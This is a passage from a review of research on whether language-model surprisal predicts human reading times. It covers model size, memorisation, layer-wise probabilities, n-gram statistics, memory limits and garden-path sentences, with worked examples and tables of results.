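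To test how the larger models used context, Oh and colleagues recalculated the surprisals of the rarest words with only the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens of context visible. Surprisals rose in every model, but more in the larger ones. Larger models therefore make better use of words far back in the text. They also learn stronger associations between nearby words.

### Memorised passages and memorised facts

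Larger models may also fit reading times worse because they have memorised the texts used in reading experiments, most of which are available online. A model that had memorised a text would assign low surprisal to every word in it. Shain and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 had done this.

*The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* searched the Pythia models' training data, and an open reconstruction of GPT-2's, for passages from five reading corpora. The only passages found in full were from the Provo corpus of 55 short passages, and most of those found occurred fewer than ten times. The researchers then trained three new models on about 21 billion tokens of text that never shared more than 11 consecutive tokens with a test passage. The largest of the three still fit reading times worst on all five corpora.

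They also deliberately leaked the test data by training the finished models on the reading passages. This lowered perplexity and worsened the fit to reading times, most of all for the largest model. Leakage would therefore exaggerate the reversal, but the reversal also occurs without it. They conclude that larger models predict rare words well because they have learned more complex associations between words, not because they have memorised exact sequences.

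That rules out only one kind of memorisation. A model can learn where Elvis Presley was born from a thousand differently worded sentences, none of them in the test. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) uses this example to argue that language models have learned too much to predict words as people do. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a reader who doesn't know the answer can't predict *Tupelo*, but a large model can. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Models also retain fixed phrases and famous documents that most people couldn't recite.

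The evidence is suggestive. Names are among the words whose reading times large models most underestimate. Oh and Linzen also cite a finding that some training on biology or physics texts improves a model's fit to the reading times of people who know the subject, while too much makes it worse. But they call the evidence preliminary, because almost none of it comes from experiments that measured what the readers knew.

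### Reading the probabilities from an earlier layer

All these studies took surprisal from the model's last layer. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why larger models seemed to fit worse. They used the logit lens to read next-word probabilities from the inner layers of 21 models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. With a suitable inner layer, the larger models fit human data at least as well as the smaller ones.

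The suitable layers depend on what the researcher measures. The table divides the layers into fifths by depth and gives the gain in fit from surprisal for each fifth, as a percentage of the best gain in that row.

| Reading data | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles, first-pass time | 93 | 100 | 98 | 85 | 59 |
| Natural Stories, self-paced | 99 | 100 | 89 | 56 | 30 |
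| Natural Stories, Maze task | 5 | 13 | 26 | 57 | 100 |
| Separate sentences, self-paced | 47 | 77 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Separate sentences, first-pass time | 74 | 67 | 70 | 75 | 100 |

Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that early layers match fast responses and late layers match slower ones. A reader's eyes leave a word after about 200 milliseconds, before much of the processing has happened, while the Maze task forces people to work out how a word fits before they can continue. The two rows for Natural Stories support this well because they use the same texts. The last two rows, which come from filler sentences in a syntax experiment, don't support it, because even first-pass times fit the last layers best there. The N400 results are also inconsistent, with late layers fitting best in some datasets and the very first layers in another.

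Comparing each model's best layer also gives larger models more chances to do well, since GPT-2 small has 12 layers and the largest OPT model has 64. *The Depth of a Prediction* notes that the 2025 study chose the best layer and measured its fit on the same data. This problem affects the claim that large models do at least as well as small ones, but not the averages in the table, which don't depend on picking a single layer.

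Hayakawa and Saggion (2026), in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, used eye-tracking data from people who had learned English as a second language and read 12 short texts. Their test was fairer because they chose the layer on 11 texts and tested it on the twelfth. The chosen layer generally still did better than the final layer, but only by a little. In 10 of the 12 models, the layer that best fit first-pass times was slightly deeper for readers with small vocabularies than for readers with large ones. The average difference was about 2% of the network's depth.

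### Shallow layers and hard sentences

Surprisal from early layers predicts reading times well on easy text. In *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing*, Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) tested these layers on difficult syntax, using reading times from more than 2,000 people. There were 24 pairs of sentences for each of five constructions. One pair was "The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm" and the same sentence with *that* after *found*. The early layers gave *remained* almost the same surprisal in both versions, and so predicted almost no extra delay in the version without *that*. The researchers suggest that these layers respond to local combinations such as "the lamb remained", which is ordinary on its own.

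Later layers came closer to the human delay, but every layer of every model underestimated it. In a further analysis with the largest Pythia model, deep layers fit best only around the difficult word in the misleading sentences. Shallower layers fit better elsewhere in those sentences and throughout the controls.

Kuribayashi and colleagues propose that people usually read shallowly and switch to deeper processing when the syntax requires it. This old idea in psycholinguistics would explain the pattern. But it is a claim about Marr's algorithmic level, and the models' layers are weak evidence for it because they include nothing that would trigger the switch. The researchers chose which words counted as difficult, and they leave how people control the two modes to later work.

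Choosing a layer by its fit doesn't by itself explain anything. A researcher who finds that layer 9 fits first-pass times best still has to say what that layer represents before drawing conclusions about readers. The exercise is more useful when someone predicts the result beforehand, because the prediction can fail. For example, the prediction that slower measures should match later layers failed for the separate sentences.

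The layers also create a difficulty for Levy's causal bottleneck, which allows each word only one surprisal. If one layer best predicts self-paced reading times for a story and another best predicts Maze times, then no single set of probabilities explains both. A defender could reply that a reader's expectations develop over a few hundred milliseconds, and that each task measures them at a different moment. This seems reasonable, but the theory would then have to specify processing steps, which it didn't need to do before.

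### When a prediction settles

Instead of choosing one layer for a whole dataset, *The Depth of a Prediction* measures how early or late the model settles on its surprisal for each word. Suppose a model has four processing steps, and two words both start at 14 bits and end at 4:

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Resolution depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word that settles early | 14 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
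| Word that settles late | 14 | 13 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0.65 |

Resolution depth is the average position of the changes, weighted by their size. The four steps have midpoints at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 of the way through the network. The changes for the first word are 6, 3, 1 and 0 bits, so its depth is (6 × 0.125 + 3 × 0.375 + 1 × 0.625) / 10 = 0.25. Final surprisal predicts equal difficulty for the two words.

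The study used ten language models and eight English corpora totaling 81,957 words. Readers took longer on words that settled late than on equally surprising words that settled early. Adding resolution depth, which measures how late a word settles, to a regression that already contained surprisal, entropy and the best single layer raised the log-likelihood of unseen data by 0.00026 per word. This made each measured reading time about 0.03% more probable on average, about a third of the improvement from adding entropy.

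Most of the gain also came from two of the eight corpora, and when the researchers treated the eight as a sample of all possible corpora, the average gain was no longer distinguishable from zero (p = 0.37). Shuffling the layers destroys the order of the steps but leaves the regression just as complicated, and the true order still did better than the shuffled one in seven of the eight corpora. So the order of the steps by which a model reaches its prediction probably carries a very small amount of information about reading.

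### Are readers using short sequences?

Small models, early layers and models near the start of training all make predictions that depend more on common words and nearby context. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that this is why they fit reading times better. On their account, reading times on ordinary text mostly reflect simple statistics about single words and two- or three-word sequences, and language models fit worse as they learn to use anything more complicated.

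Their main argument is about timing. People usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and preparing an eye movement takes at least 110 milliseconds. So a reader has to start preparing to leave a word at most about 450 milliseconds after first seeing the previous one. By then, the N400 to the previous word is still under way, and the later responses that researchers associate with integrating it into the sentence haven't begun. The reader can hardly have used a complete interpretation of the preceding text to decide how long to look, but could have used n-gram statistics, which require recognising only the last word or two.

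Michaelov and Levy first calculated n-gram surprisals from counts of sequences in six text collections, the largest with trillions of tokens, and correlated them with eye movements on the Provo passages. Surprisal correlated best with reading times when it was based on a word's frequency or on the one preceding word, and each further word of context lowered the correlation. In a second experiment, they followed the Pythia models through training. In almost all cases, a model's surprisals correlated best with reading times at about the point in training when they most resembled n-gram surprisals. First-pass and go-past times followed two-word statistics most closely, while first-fixation duration and total time on a word followed three-word statistics.

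These are simple correlations, and rare words are also long, so part of frequency's success must come from word length. The first result also conflicts with that of Goodkind and Bicknell, who controlled for length and frequency in their regressions and found that the 5-gram model did clearly better than the 2-gram model. Michaelov and Levy point out that the earlier n-gram studies used only about a billion words. The time-course argument is stronger, at least for first-pass times, but it is weaker for go-past and total times, which include later rereading.

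Levy argued in 2008 that an effect of word pairs on reading doesn't show that readers keep statistics on them. But that argument doesn't explain why two-word statistics now seem to fit reading times at least as well as richer ones. Michaelov and Levy limit the proposal to ordinary text. They accept that distant context affects reading, but expect the effect to appear mainly in sentences that experimenters have written to be difficult.

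*A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a check in Chinese. It tested five Chinese models, all trained on the same 30 billion tokens, on three eye-tracking corpora. The table gives the gain in log-likelihood for total reading time. Because the corpora differ in size, the gains can be meaningfully compared only within a row.

| Text | 14 million weights | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
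|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1216 | 2219 | 2506 | 2610 | 2642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

For the news and encyclopedia passages, fit worsens with size among the larger models, and models whose surprisals stay closer to n-gram statistics fit better. For the novel, fit keeps improving with size, and closeness to n-gram statistics doesn't explain it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that genre matters, because news and encyclopedias contain many names and facts that a large model may have learned but a reader may not know, whereas a novel introduces its own characters. But Oh and colleagues found the same reversal in an English novel, an Agatha Christie mystery, so genre can't fully explain the difference. The Chinese novel was also a translation, and its readers were bilingual.

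### Surprisal from an imperfect memory

Readers who have forgotten part of the context will give upcoming words different probabilities than a model that can use all of it. A transformer keeps a record of every word in its context window, which often holds thousands of words, and the record doesn't fade. Oh and Linzen cite experiments in which a passage occurred twice in a text. The language models gave the repeated words probabilities near one, while people predicted them less accurately, and their reading sped up less than it would have with perfect memory.

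Lossy-context surprisal, as Futrell, Gibson and Levy proposed it, allows for such forgetting. From what remains of the context, and from knowledge of the language, the reader infers what the full context could have been, and predicts the next word by averaging over those possibilities. The difficulty of the word is its surprisal given the memory, averaged over the different things the reader might remember:

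difficulty ∝ Σ p(memory | context) × [−log₂ p(word | memory)]

Take their case of *out* in a sentence about Bob throwing out the trash. Suppose that when *threw* has faded, the reader gives it a probability of 1/8 of having been the verb, and that *out* can't follow any of the alternatives. (These numbers are invented.)

| | "threw the trash *out*" | *out* after a long description of the trash |
|---|---|---|
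| Surprisal if the reader remembers *threw* | −log₂ 1/4 = 2 bits | −log₂ 1/2 = 1 bit |
| Surprisal if *threw* has faded | −log₂ (1/8 × 1/4) = 5 bits | −log₂ (1/8 × 1/2) = 4 bits |
| Chance that it has faded | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3 bits | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 bits |

The long description makes *out* easier to predict with perfect memory but harder with imperfect memory, as it does for people. The result depends on the rate of forgetting, which the original surprisal theory doesn't include. Setting that rate moves the theory partway from Marr's computational level to his algorithmic level.

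Oh and Linzen describe a model by Hahn and colleagues (2022) in which memory is more likely to lose common words than rare ones. Hahn and colleagues applied it to sentences with nested clauses, such as "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt". People slow down at the main verb, *ate*, far more than language model surprisal predicts. Reducing the contribution of the common words brought the predictions there closer to people's reading times.

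### Limiting a transformer's attention

Researchers can also limit a transformer's memory by restricting its attention to earlier words. Several studies had reported a better fit to reading times after giving recent words more weight or showing the model only a few words at a time. Each study tested only one limit, so *Beyond Static and Linear* (Bu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several in the same setting.

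Two of the limits depended on distance. One subtracted a penalty that grew steadily with each word in between, and the other cut off each layer's attention after two, three or five tokens. The remaining two limits depended on which words came in between. In one, each of those words could weaken the memory of what preceded it by an amount that the model learned. In the other, a word that attracted a lot of attention left less for earlier words. Psychologists make a similar distinction between memories fading and similar memories interfering with each other.

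Bu and colleagues trained every version in two sizes on three collections of text, of 10 million to 2 billion tokens, and tested them on six English reading corpora. The limits that depended on the intervening words fit reading times best, but none of the limits fit significantly better than ordinary attention.

*Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports that models with fading memory learned language better from the same text, but their surprisals fit self-paced reading times less well. The log-likelihood fell by 176 for models trained on 10 million words and by 98 for those trained on 100 million.

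These failures show that adding a human limitation to a transformer doesn't automatically make its probabilities more human. They don't show that human memory is irrelevant, because the models in both studies learned from far less text than the ones that Oh and Linzen call superhuman, and so may have had less excess knowledge to lose. The successes on specific constructions, such as the nested clauses and some garden-path sentences, are more persuasive than an average gain on newspapers and novels would be, because the theory predicts which word in those constructions should become harder and explains why.

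### Making models less superhuman

Oh and Linzen want researchers to build language models with about as much knowledge and memory as people have. They suggest training on at most 100 million words, with more speech and children's text, and removing facts that most readers wouldn't know. They would also change the training objective. Standard training rewards only the exact next word, so a model trained on text about Elvis puts its probability on *Tupelo* as his birthplace. A reader who has forgotten where he was born still expects some city, and a training method that gave partial credit for similar words might produce vaguer, more human predictions. For short-term memory, they recommend trying recurrent networks, which compress all earlier text into a summary of fixed size.

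Buxó-Lugo and colleagues object that adjusting language models to fit reading times turns human behaviour into a benchmark. Researchers used to start from principles about the mind and test whether the predictions matched people's behaviour, but now they start from a model that predicts text well and adjust it until it matches. Making a model forget also changes the algorithm that computes surprisal, so researchers who do this commit themselves to a claim about mental processes and ought to defend it. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues think the decline in fit should instead have led researchers to conclude either that surprisal is useful only up to a point or that psychologists need to ask what limits on the mind would make a worse estimate of surprisal a better predictor.

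The objection applies to some of this work. If a researcher tries a dozen ways of modeling forgetting and keeps the one with the highest log-likelihood, we learn little about memory from the result, for the same reason that we learn little about processing from the best-fitting layer. The objection applies less well to Oh and Linzen, who begin with a claim about why the models fail. They also ask what people retain in short-term memory, which is close to the question about the mind's limits that Buxó-Lugo and colleagues want psychologists to ask. The objection also applies less well to lossy-context surprisal, which started from a principle about memory rather than from a disappointing fit.

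Evidence about readers that doesn't come from the reading times the model has to fit would settle the dispute, and Oh and Linzen propose experiments to collect it. In one, people would read sentences containing facts and then fill in a questionnaire about which facts they had already known. If superhuman knowledge is the problem, large models should underestimate reading times at *Tupelo* for people who didn't know where Elvis was born, and predict them much better for people who did. In another, people would read texts that require them to recall a list or a character's name after different amounts of intervening text. The experimenters could measure how quickly people forget, and give a model's memory the same forgetting rate before checking how well its surprisals fit reading times.

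## Whether surprisal explains the difficulty of garden-path sentences

Garden-path sentences are a harder test of surprisal theory than newspapers and novels, because they cause long delays and the theory predicts how long those delays should be. On Levy's account, people slow down at *was* in "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion" only because the word is improbable there. Each bit of surprisal should therefore add as much reading time as it does in an easy sentence.

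The older explanation is that readers keep only one or a few analyses of a sentence in mind. When a word fits none of them, readers have to build another, and this reanalysis takes extra time. van Schijndel and Linzen (2021), in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*, call this a two-stage account. Surprisal theory is a one-stage account, in which readers never discard an analysis and so never have to rebuild one. If a word's improbability produced the whole delay in garden-path sentences, reanalysis would not be needed to explain that delay.

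### From easy sentences to hard ones

Experimenters usually mix their test sentences with fillers, which are sentences without the construction being studied. Van Schijndel and Linzen used the fillers to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time. They then multiplied this rate by the difference in surprisal between a garden-path sentence and its control to predict the extra reading time. The estimate doesn't use reading times from the garden-path sentences, so those times could contradict the prediction.

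They illustrate the size of the problem with "Even though the girl phoned the instructor was very upset with her". Readers first take the instructor to be the person the girl phoned, and a comma after *phoned* prevents the mistake. An earlier experiment had found a delay of 70 milliseconds in sentences of this type. To explain that delay at the rate Smith and Levy reported, about 4 milliseconds per bit, the surprisal of *was* would have to be 70 / 4 = 17.5 bits higher without the comma than with it. *Was* would then have to be 2^17.5, or about 185,000, times more probable with the comma.

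To find out whether the difference is that large, van Schijndel and Linzen used a recurrent neural network trained on 80 million words of Wikipedia. Wikipedia sentences average 27 words, and a network trained on them might underestimate how surprising people find complicated syntax. The researchers therefore trained a second network on soap opera dialogue, where sentences average nine words. Both networks gave a rate of about 2 milliseconds per bit, spread over the three words after the surprising one.

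In the self-paced reading data, people's delays averaged 15 to 28 milliseconds, depending on the type of garden-path sentence. Both networks predicted a delay for all three types, but a much shorter one. Assuming more delay per bit of surprisal would not have solved this, because the networks predicted a slightly longer delay for sentences like the one about the hiker than for sentences like the one about the instructor, while people were delayed more by the instructor type. But only 73 people had read one of the types and 224 the other two, which was too few to rank the three types reliably.

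Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, repeated the test with 2,000 people. They wrote 24 sets of sentences in which all three types shared the critical word and the two words after it.

| Garden-path sentence | What readers first assume | What the control adds |
|---|---|---|
| The girl found the lamb *remained* relatively calm | She found a lamb | *that* after *found* |
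| When the girl attacked the lamb *remained* relatively calm | She attacked the lamb | a comma after *attacked* |
| The girl fed the lamb *remained* relatively calm | She gave the lamb food | *who was* before *fed* |

The last sentence means that somebody fed the girl some lamb. Each participant read only four sentences of each kind, because people read a construction faster as they get used to it. Each sentence still had between 220 and 440 readers.

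People slowed down most on the *fed* sentences, less on the *attacked* sentences and least on the *found* sentences. Surprisal didn't predict this order, and it explained only part of the variation between sentences of the same type. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) summarises the gap between the predicted and actual slowdown for the *fed* sentences. People took over 300 milliseconds longer to read the three words from *remained* onwards than they did in the control. GPT-2's surprisal was about 4 bits higher, and each bit added about 2 milliseconds in the fillers, so surprisal predicted a slowdown of only about 8 milliseconds.

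These results showed that the predicted delays were too short, but not why. In self-paced reading, a long pause before the next button press could mean that a word was hard to recognise, that it was hard to fit into the sentence, or that the participant was trying to remember how the sentence began.

### Following the eyes

In their eye-tracking study, Timkey and colleagues used Huang and colleagues' sentences but showed each one whole, on a single line, so that people could look back at earlier words. They tested 424 native English speakers at four American universities and excluded those who blinked too much or got too many questions about the filler sentences wrong, which left 368.

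The researchers obtained 409 sets of surprisal estimates, so that a failure could not be due to one unsuitable model. The models included four sizes of GPT-2, Pythia models saved at 19 points in their training, and more than a hundred recurrent networks. Some models had memory limits meant to resemble people's, and others built explicit syntactic trees. For each set, the researchers estimated how surprisal affected reading times in 40 filler sentences from news and fiction, controlling for word length, frequency and position. They then used these estimates to predict the effects in the test sentences.

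The table gives the average increase over the control sentences for each of the three types of garden-path sentence, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Word | People | Closest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reading time | critical | 17 ms (6 to 27) | 12 ms (GPT-2) |
| Forward reading time | next | 16 ms (6 to 26) | 12 ms (GPT-2) |
| Rate of regressions | critical | 92% (69 to 118) | 8% (Pythia) |
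| Rate of regressions | next | 102% (79 to 126) | 21% (GPT-2) |
| Regressive go-past time | critical | 313 ms (218 to 406) | 29 ms (a model that builds trees) |
| Regressive go-past time | next | 584 ms (441 to 712) | 29 ms (a recurrent network) |

When readers moved straight on from the word, surprisal predicted roughly the right delay. But they looked back almost twice as often as in the control sentences, and no model predicted an increase near that size. When they looked back, they took hundreds of milliseconds longer to get past the word than readers who looked back in the controls. The predicted delays were 11 to 20 times too small, and three of the model families predicted that this time would be shorter at the next word. Readers also looked at a word for 51 milliseconds longer before going back, but the largest predicted increase was 6 milliseconds.

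Smaller effects are easier to match, but that doesn't fully explain the better result for forward reading. In the fillers, each bit of surprisal added more to forward reading time than to the time on a word before a regression. The models therefore often predicted larger effects on forward reading than on rereading, whereas people showed the reverse.

Relative clauses gave a similar result. Timkey and colleagues compared "The bus driver who the kids followed" with "The bus driver who followed the kids". Forward reading time at *the* was 17 milliseconds longer in the first version, and GPT-2 predicted 14. Regressions, in which readers look back at earlier words, rose by 109% at *the* and 154% at *kids*, but the largest predicted increases were 36% and 24%. At the verb, where other researchers have found most of the difficulty, readers looked back slightly less often in the first version than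 in the easier second one.

Timkey and colleagues conclude that language models' expectations are probably close to people's, since they predict forward reading so well. If so, wrong probabilities would not explain why the models fail to predict rereading. Timkey and colleagues also point out that the failure was the same across all the models.

The evidence for this is good but not decisive. The interval for the 17-millisecond estimate runs from 6 to 27, so predictions of very different sizes would have matched it. In the *fed* sentences, forward reading time at the next word rose by 33 milliseconds, three times GPT-2's prediction. The 409 sets of estimates are also far from independent, since models trained on similar text tend to produce similar surprisals.

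Sorting trials by whether readers looked back also affects the average reading times. Suppose that 10 of 100 readers look back in the control sentence and 20 in the garden-path sentence. The ten extra readers are probably the ones who had the most trouble, and their times are excluded from the forward-reading average. The remaining readers would show a fairly small delay whatever its cause. So the match between surprisal's predictions and forward reading times doesn't prove that those readers were only updating probabilities. This problem doesn't apply to surprisal's failure to predict how often people look back, because that measure includes every trial on which people looked at the word.

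### More bits or a different curve

A defender of surprisal theory could hope that a better model would assign *was* a high enough surprisal to predict the rereading. Timkey and colleagues calculated how high it would have to be. They took 12.4 milliseconds per bit, the top of the range for the largest rate they had estimated for regressive go-past time. To reach even the lowest plausible value for the effect at the next word, which they put at 419 milliseconds, the garden-path sentence would need about 34 bits more surprisal than the control. (The 441 milliseconds in their main results would need about 36.)

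The highest surprisal that the model with this rate gave to any word in the test sentences was 25 bits. Suppose that a critical word had 25 bits in the garden-path sentence and was completely certain in the control. The predicted effect would be

25 bits × 12.4 ms per bit = 310 ms

This is still well short of the 584 milliseconds at the next word. It almost exactly matches the 313 milliseconds at the critical word, so the argument is weaker there, but the match requires both the most generous rate and an impossible control sentence. At the same rate, the 4 bits that GPT-2 assigned to the *fed* sentences in the earlier study would add about 50 milliseconds.

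Stronger language models are unlikely to explain garden-path difficulty better. Larger models with more training predicted smaller garden-path effects, and such models also tend to fit ordinary reading times worse. Timkey and colleagues also doubt that surprisal from a different layer would close the gap between predicted and observed rereading, since late layers tend to fit late reading measures best and their estimates already came from the last layer.

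Reading time may also not rise linearly with surprisal. If it rose faster and faster, as in Hoover and colleagues' theory of repeated guessing, a rate estimated mostly from easy words would be too low for hard ones. Timkey and colleagues tested this without assuming any particular curve. They sorted the garden-path sentences into four groups by GPT-2's surprisal for the critical word, then matched each group with filler words in the same range of surprisal and at similar positions in the sentence.

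If reading time depended only on surprisal, the matched words should have taken about equally long to read. But for words with 12 to 15 bits of surprisal, regressive go-past time at the following word averaged 802 milliseconds in the fillers and 1,840 in the garden-path sentences. The other groups showed the same pattern, and differences in word length and frequency didn't explain it. A curve steep enough to predict 1,840 milliseconds at this level of surprisal would predict far too much rereading in ordinary sentences.

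This rules out any single rising curve that relates these surprisal estimates to rereading in both kinds of sentence, but not one based on readers' own surprisal. Two words that each have 13 bits of surprisal for GPT-2 may have 13 and 40 for a reader, in which case they weren't properly matched. This possibility is more than hypothetical, because Yoshida and colleagues have since trained GPT-2 on garden-path reading times and obtained surprisals that predict most of the self-paced delay. But anyone who favors this explanation still has to say why the reader's probability is so much lower than the model's in these sentences, when the two seem to agree well enough in others.

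### A separate cost of reanalysis

Timkey and colleagues think the cause is a repair process that begins only when the reader can't fit a word into the sentence and has to go back and revise the analysis. On most trials, the reader fits the word in and moves on, and surprisal predicts the small delay. An average over both kinds of trial would hide this difference. If eight readers in ten slowed down by 15 milliseconds and the other two by 500, the average would be 112 milliseconds, which is far from the delay of any one reader.

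One experiment recorded eye movements and brain responses together while people read sentences with an anomalous last word. The anomaly produced an N400 on every kind of trial, but a large P600 appeared only when the reader looked back. This fits the idea that rereading involves a process that ordinary reading doesn't, although the experiment tested anomalous endings rather than the misleading beginnings of garden-path sentences.

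On this view, surprisal might measure only how hard a word is to recognise, or it might also measure the effort of successfully fitting the word into the sentence. E-Z Reader, a well-known computer model of eye movements, roughly matches the first possibility. In that model, recognising a word determines when the eyes move on, and fitting the word into the sentence matters only when that fails. The eye-tracking results are compatible with both possibilities.

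They also don't show what makes readers look back. The reader may notice that two interpretations conflict, fail to retrieve an earlier word from memory, or find that no remaining analysis fits. A full theory would have to predict how often this happens and how long the repair takes. Timkey and colleagues don't offer one, and they leave the 313 and 584 milliseconds for future models to explain. Surprisal theory has failed a precise test here, but most theories of reanalysis have been too vague to be tested this way. Van Schijndel and Linzen similarly credit surprisal theory with making much stronger predictions about the size of a delay than theories stated only in words.

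In self-paced reading, surprisal had predicted too short a delay. When the researchers split the human measurements by where the eyes went next, they found that most of the discrepancy came from rereading. They didn't need to know how GPT-2 or any of the other models computes a probability, so a model's opacity needn't prevent a psychologist from finding out which part of reading its surprisals fail to predict. It does make it harder to find out why, because nobody can list the analyses that GPT-2 maintains when it reaches *was*, or remove one to see what changes.

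### Whether language models keep too many analyses open

One possible reason that *was* may be less surprising to language models than to people is that the models can keep more analyses of the sentence available at once. A reader who has settled on the analysis in which the hiker is looking for a dog has no analysis in which *was* can come next. A model that still gives the other analysis some probability will assign *was* a lower surprisal. In *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, Timkey and colleagues call this the parse multiplicity mismatch hypothesis (a parse is one syntactic analysis of a sentence). If it is right, surprisal theory could be correct and reanalysis unnecessary, provided that the surprisals come from a model that keeps as few analyses as people do.

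An earlier example shows how this could work. After "The hiker found the dog", the analysis in which the hiker found a dog had a probability of 0.9, and the analysis in which "the dog" begins a new clause had a probability of 0.1. *Was* had a probability of 0.2 in the new-clause analysis and zero in the other. A neural network never assigns a word a probability of exactly zero, so suppose that it assigns *was* 0.0008 under the wrong analysis, in which the hiker found a dog. In the control sentence, where the new clause is certain, *was* has a surprisal of 2.32 bits.

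| Analyses the model keeps | Probability of *was* | Surprisal | Excess over the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 × 0.0008 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0207 | 5.59 bits | 3.27 bits |
| Only the wrong one | 0.0008 | 10.29 bits | 7.97 bits |

At 2 milliseconds per bit, dropping the correct analysis increases the predicted effect only from about 7 milliseconds to about 16.

Nobody can run this test on GPT-2, so the researchers used recurrent neural network grammars, which learn from sentences with syntactic trees and predict both the next word and the next step in building the tree. After each word, a program kept the most probable analyses and discarded the rest. The researchers set the number it kept to twelve different values from 1 to 1,000. To calculate a word's probability, the program averaged the network's predictions over the analyses it had kept, giving more weight to the more probable ones.

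They trained 20 of these networks, half on 100 million words chosen to resemble what a child hears and reads before adulthood, and half on 42 million words from a collection widely used for such models. The networks also differed in how early they predicted a phrase's structure. As before, the researchers estimated the effect of surprisal on reading times from the filler sentences and then predicted the delays in the three types of garden-path sentence, this time for Huang and colleagues' self-paced reading data.

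Keeping fewer analyses increased the predicted delays, which were largest with between two and ten. But the delays were smallest with only one, because that analysis was usually so poor that the critical word was almost as surprising in the control sentence as in the garden-path sentence.

But even the largest predicted delays were far shorter than the human ones. The fillers were also a problem for the hypothesis. If people can hold only a few analyses at a time, the same small number should work best for both fillers and garden-path sentences. Yet surprisal fit the fillers' reading times better when the networks kept more analyses, with little further gain beyond about 25.

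The researchers then tested two extreme cases. In the first, they gave a network only wrong interpretations. They kept 1,000 analyses, sorted them by hand, and used only those with the wrong reading, such as the ones in which the girl gave food to the lamb. In the second, they made sure the right analysis was available, since the program sometimes missed it even among 1,000. They replaced the misleading verb with an unambiguous one, for example *given* instead of *fed*, collected the resulting analyses, and put the original verb back. The predicted delay was longer in the first case, as the hypothesis implies, but in both cases it was still orders of magnitude too short.

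The number of analyses therefore can't account for the gap in these networks. The example suggests that the gap arises because the next word's surprisal is too low even when a network has only the wrong analysis. Timkey and colleagues argue that changing how the network chooses which analyses to keep wouldn't help, because it wouldn't change the word's surprisal under the wrong analysis.

A surprisal theorist could answer that people have a stricter grammar than these networks, and so give *was* a probability much closer to zero when their analysis rules it out. Its surprisal could then be arbitrarily large. But if a reader has only the wrong analysis, and their grammar gives *was* a probability of zero, its surprisal is infinite and the theory predicts that they will never get past the word. Most readers recover within a second or two, which requires finding an analysis they didn't have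 before. The time this reanalysis takes needn't depend on how improbable the word was.

Timkey and colleagues suggest that surprisal from a model that keeps few analyses of a sentence could account for the difficulty of reading when no repair is needed. They also suggest that a sudden jump in this surprisal, perhaps relative to the word's frequency, could signal that the reader has to go back. Explaining how long the repair takes would then require a separate theory. Nobody has yet tested whether such jumps predict regressions better than GPT-2's surprisals do.

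### Counting only the change in structure

*Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (Zhou, Stanojević and Hale, 2026) offers another explanation of garden-path sentences without a repair process. It keeps Levy's idea that difficulty comes from revising beliefs, but counts only beliefs about syntactic structure. Hale, who first proposed surprisal theory, and his coauthors attribute the theory's failure on these sentences to its representation-agnosticism, which others had considered an advantage. They argue that surprisal adds up every kind of change in belief and so hides the change in syntactic beliefs, which matters most in these sentences.

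Zhou and colleagues would count only the 3.32 bits that came from the change of structure, out of the 5.64 bits at *was* in the hiker sentence. They would count none of the 5.64 bits at *limped* in "The hiker found that the dog limped", because the structure was already certain.

To measure the change in real sentences, they trained a version of RoBERTa to assign probabilities to complete syntactic trees, with the words still to come hidden. This resembles what Huang and colleagues' participants saw, since dashes on the screen showed them how many words were left. The researchers compared the probabilities before and after each word using a family of measures called Rényi divergences:

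update = 1/(α − 1) × log₂ Σ after(T) × [after(T) / before(T)]^(α − 1)

As α approaches 1, this becomes the relative entropy that Levy used. Larger values of α give more weight to the trees whose probability has grown the most. Suppose a word raises the probability of a new clause from 0.1 to 0.8 and lowers the probability of the other analysis from 0.9 to 0.2. The update is 1.97 bits by Levy's measure and 2.69 bits when α is 2.

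This measure put the three types in the right order, with *fed* hardest and *found* easiest. Surprisal from a version of RoBERTa trained on the same sentences predicted that the *fed* sentences would be about as easy as the *found* sentences. The order was still right when the researchers estimated the effect of the update only from fillers. Larger values of α gave predictions closer to the human delays, which suggests that readers are affected mainly by changes to the few most likely analyses.

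Even so, the predicted delays were too short, especially when the rate came from the fillers. In Levy's measure, the update is one part of the word's surprisal, so it can never exceed that surprisal under the same probabilities. Counting only structure can therefore predict longer delays only if a bit of structural change adds more time than a bit of surprisal. The measure also did no better than surprisal at predicting which sentences of the same type people find harder. It worked with one scheme for drawing syntactic trees, but preliminary results with a more common scheme often didn't match people's results, so its success depends partly on choices the theory doesn't explain.

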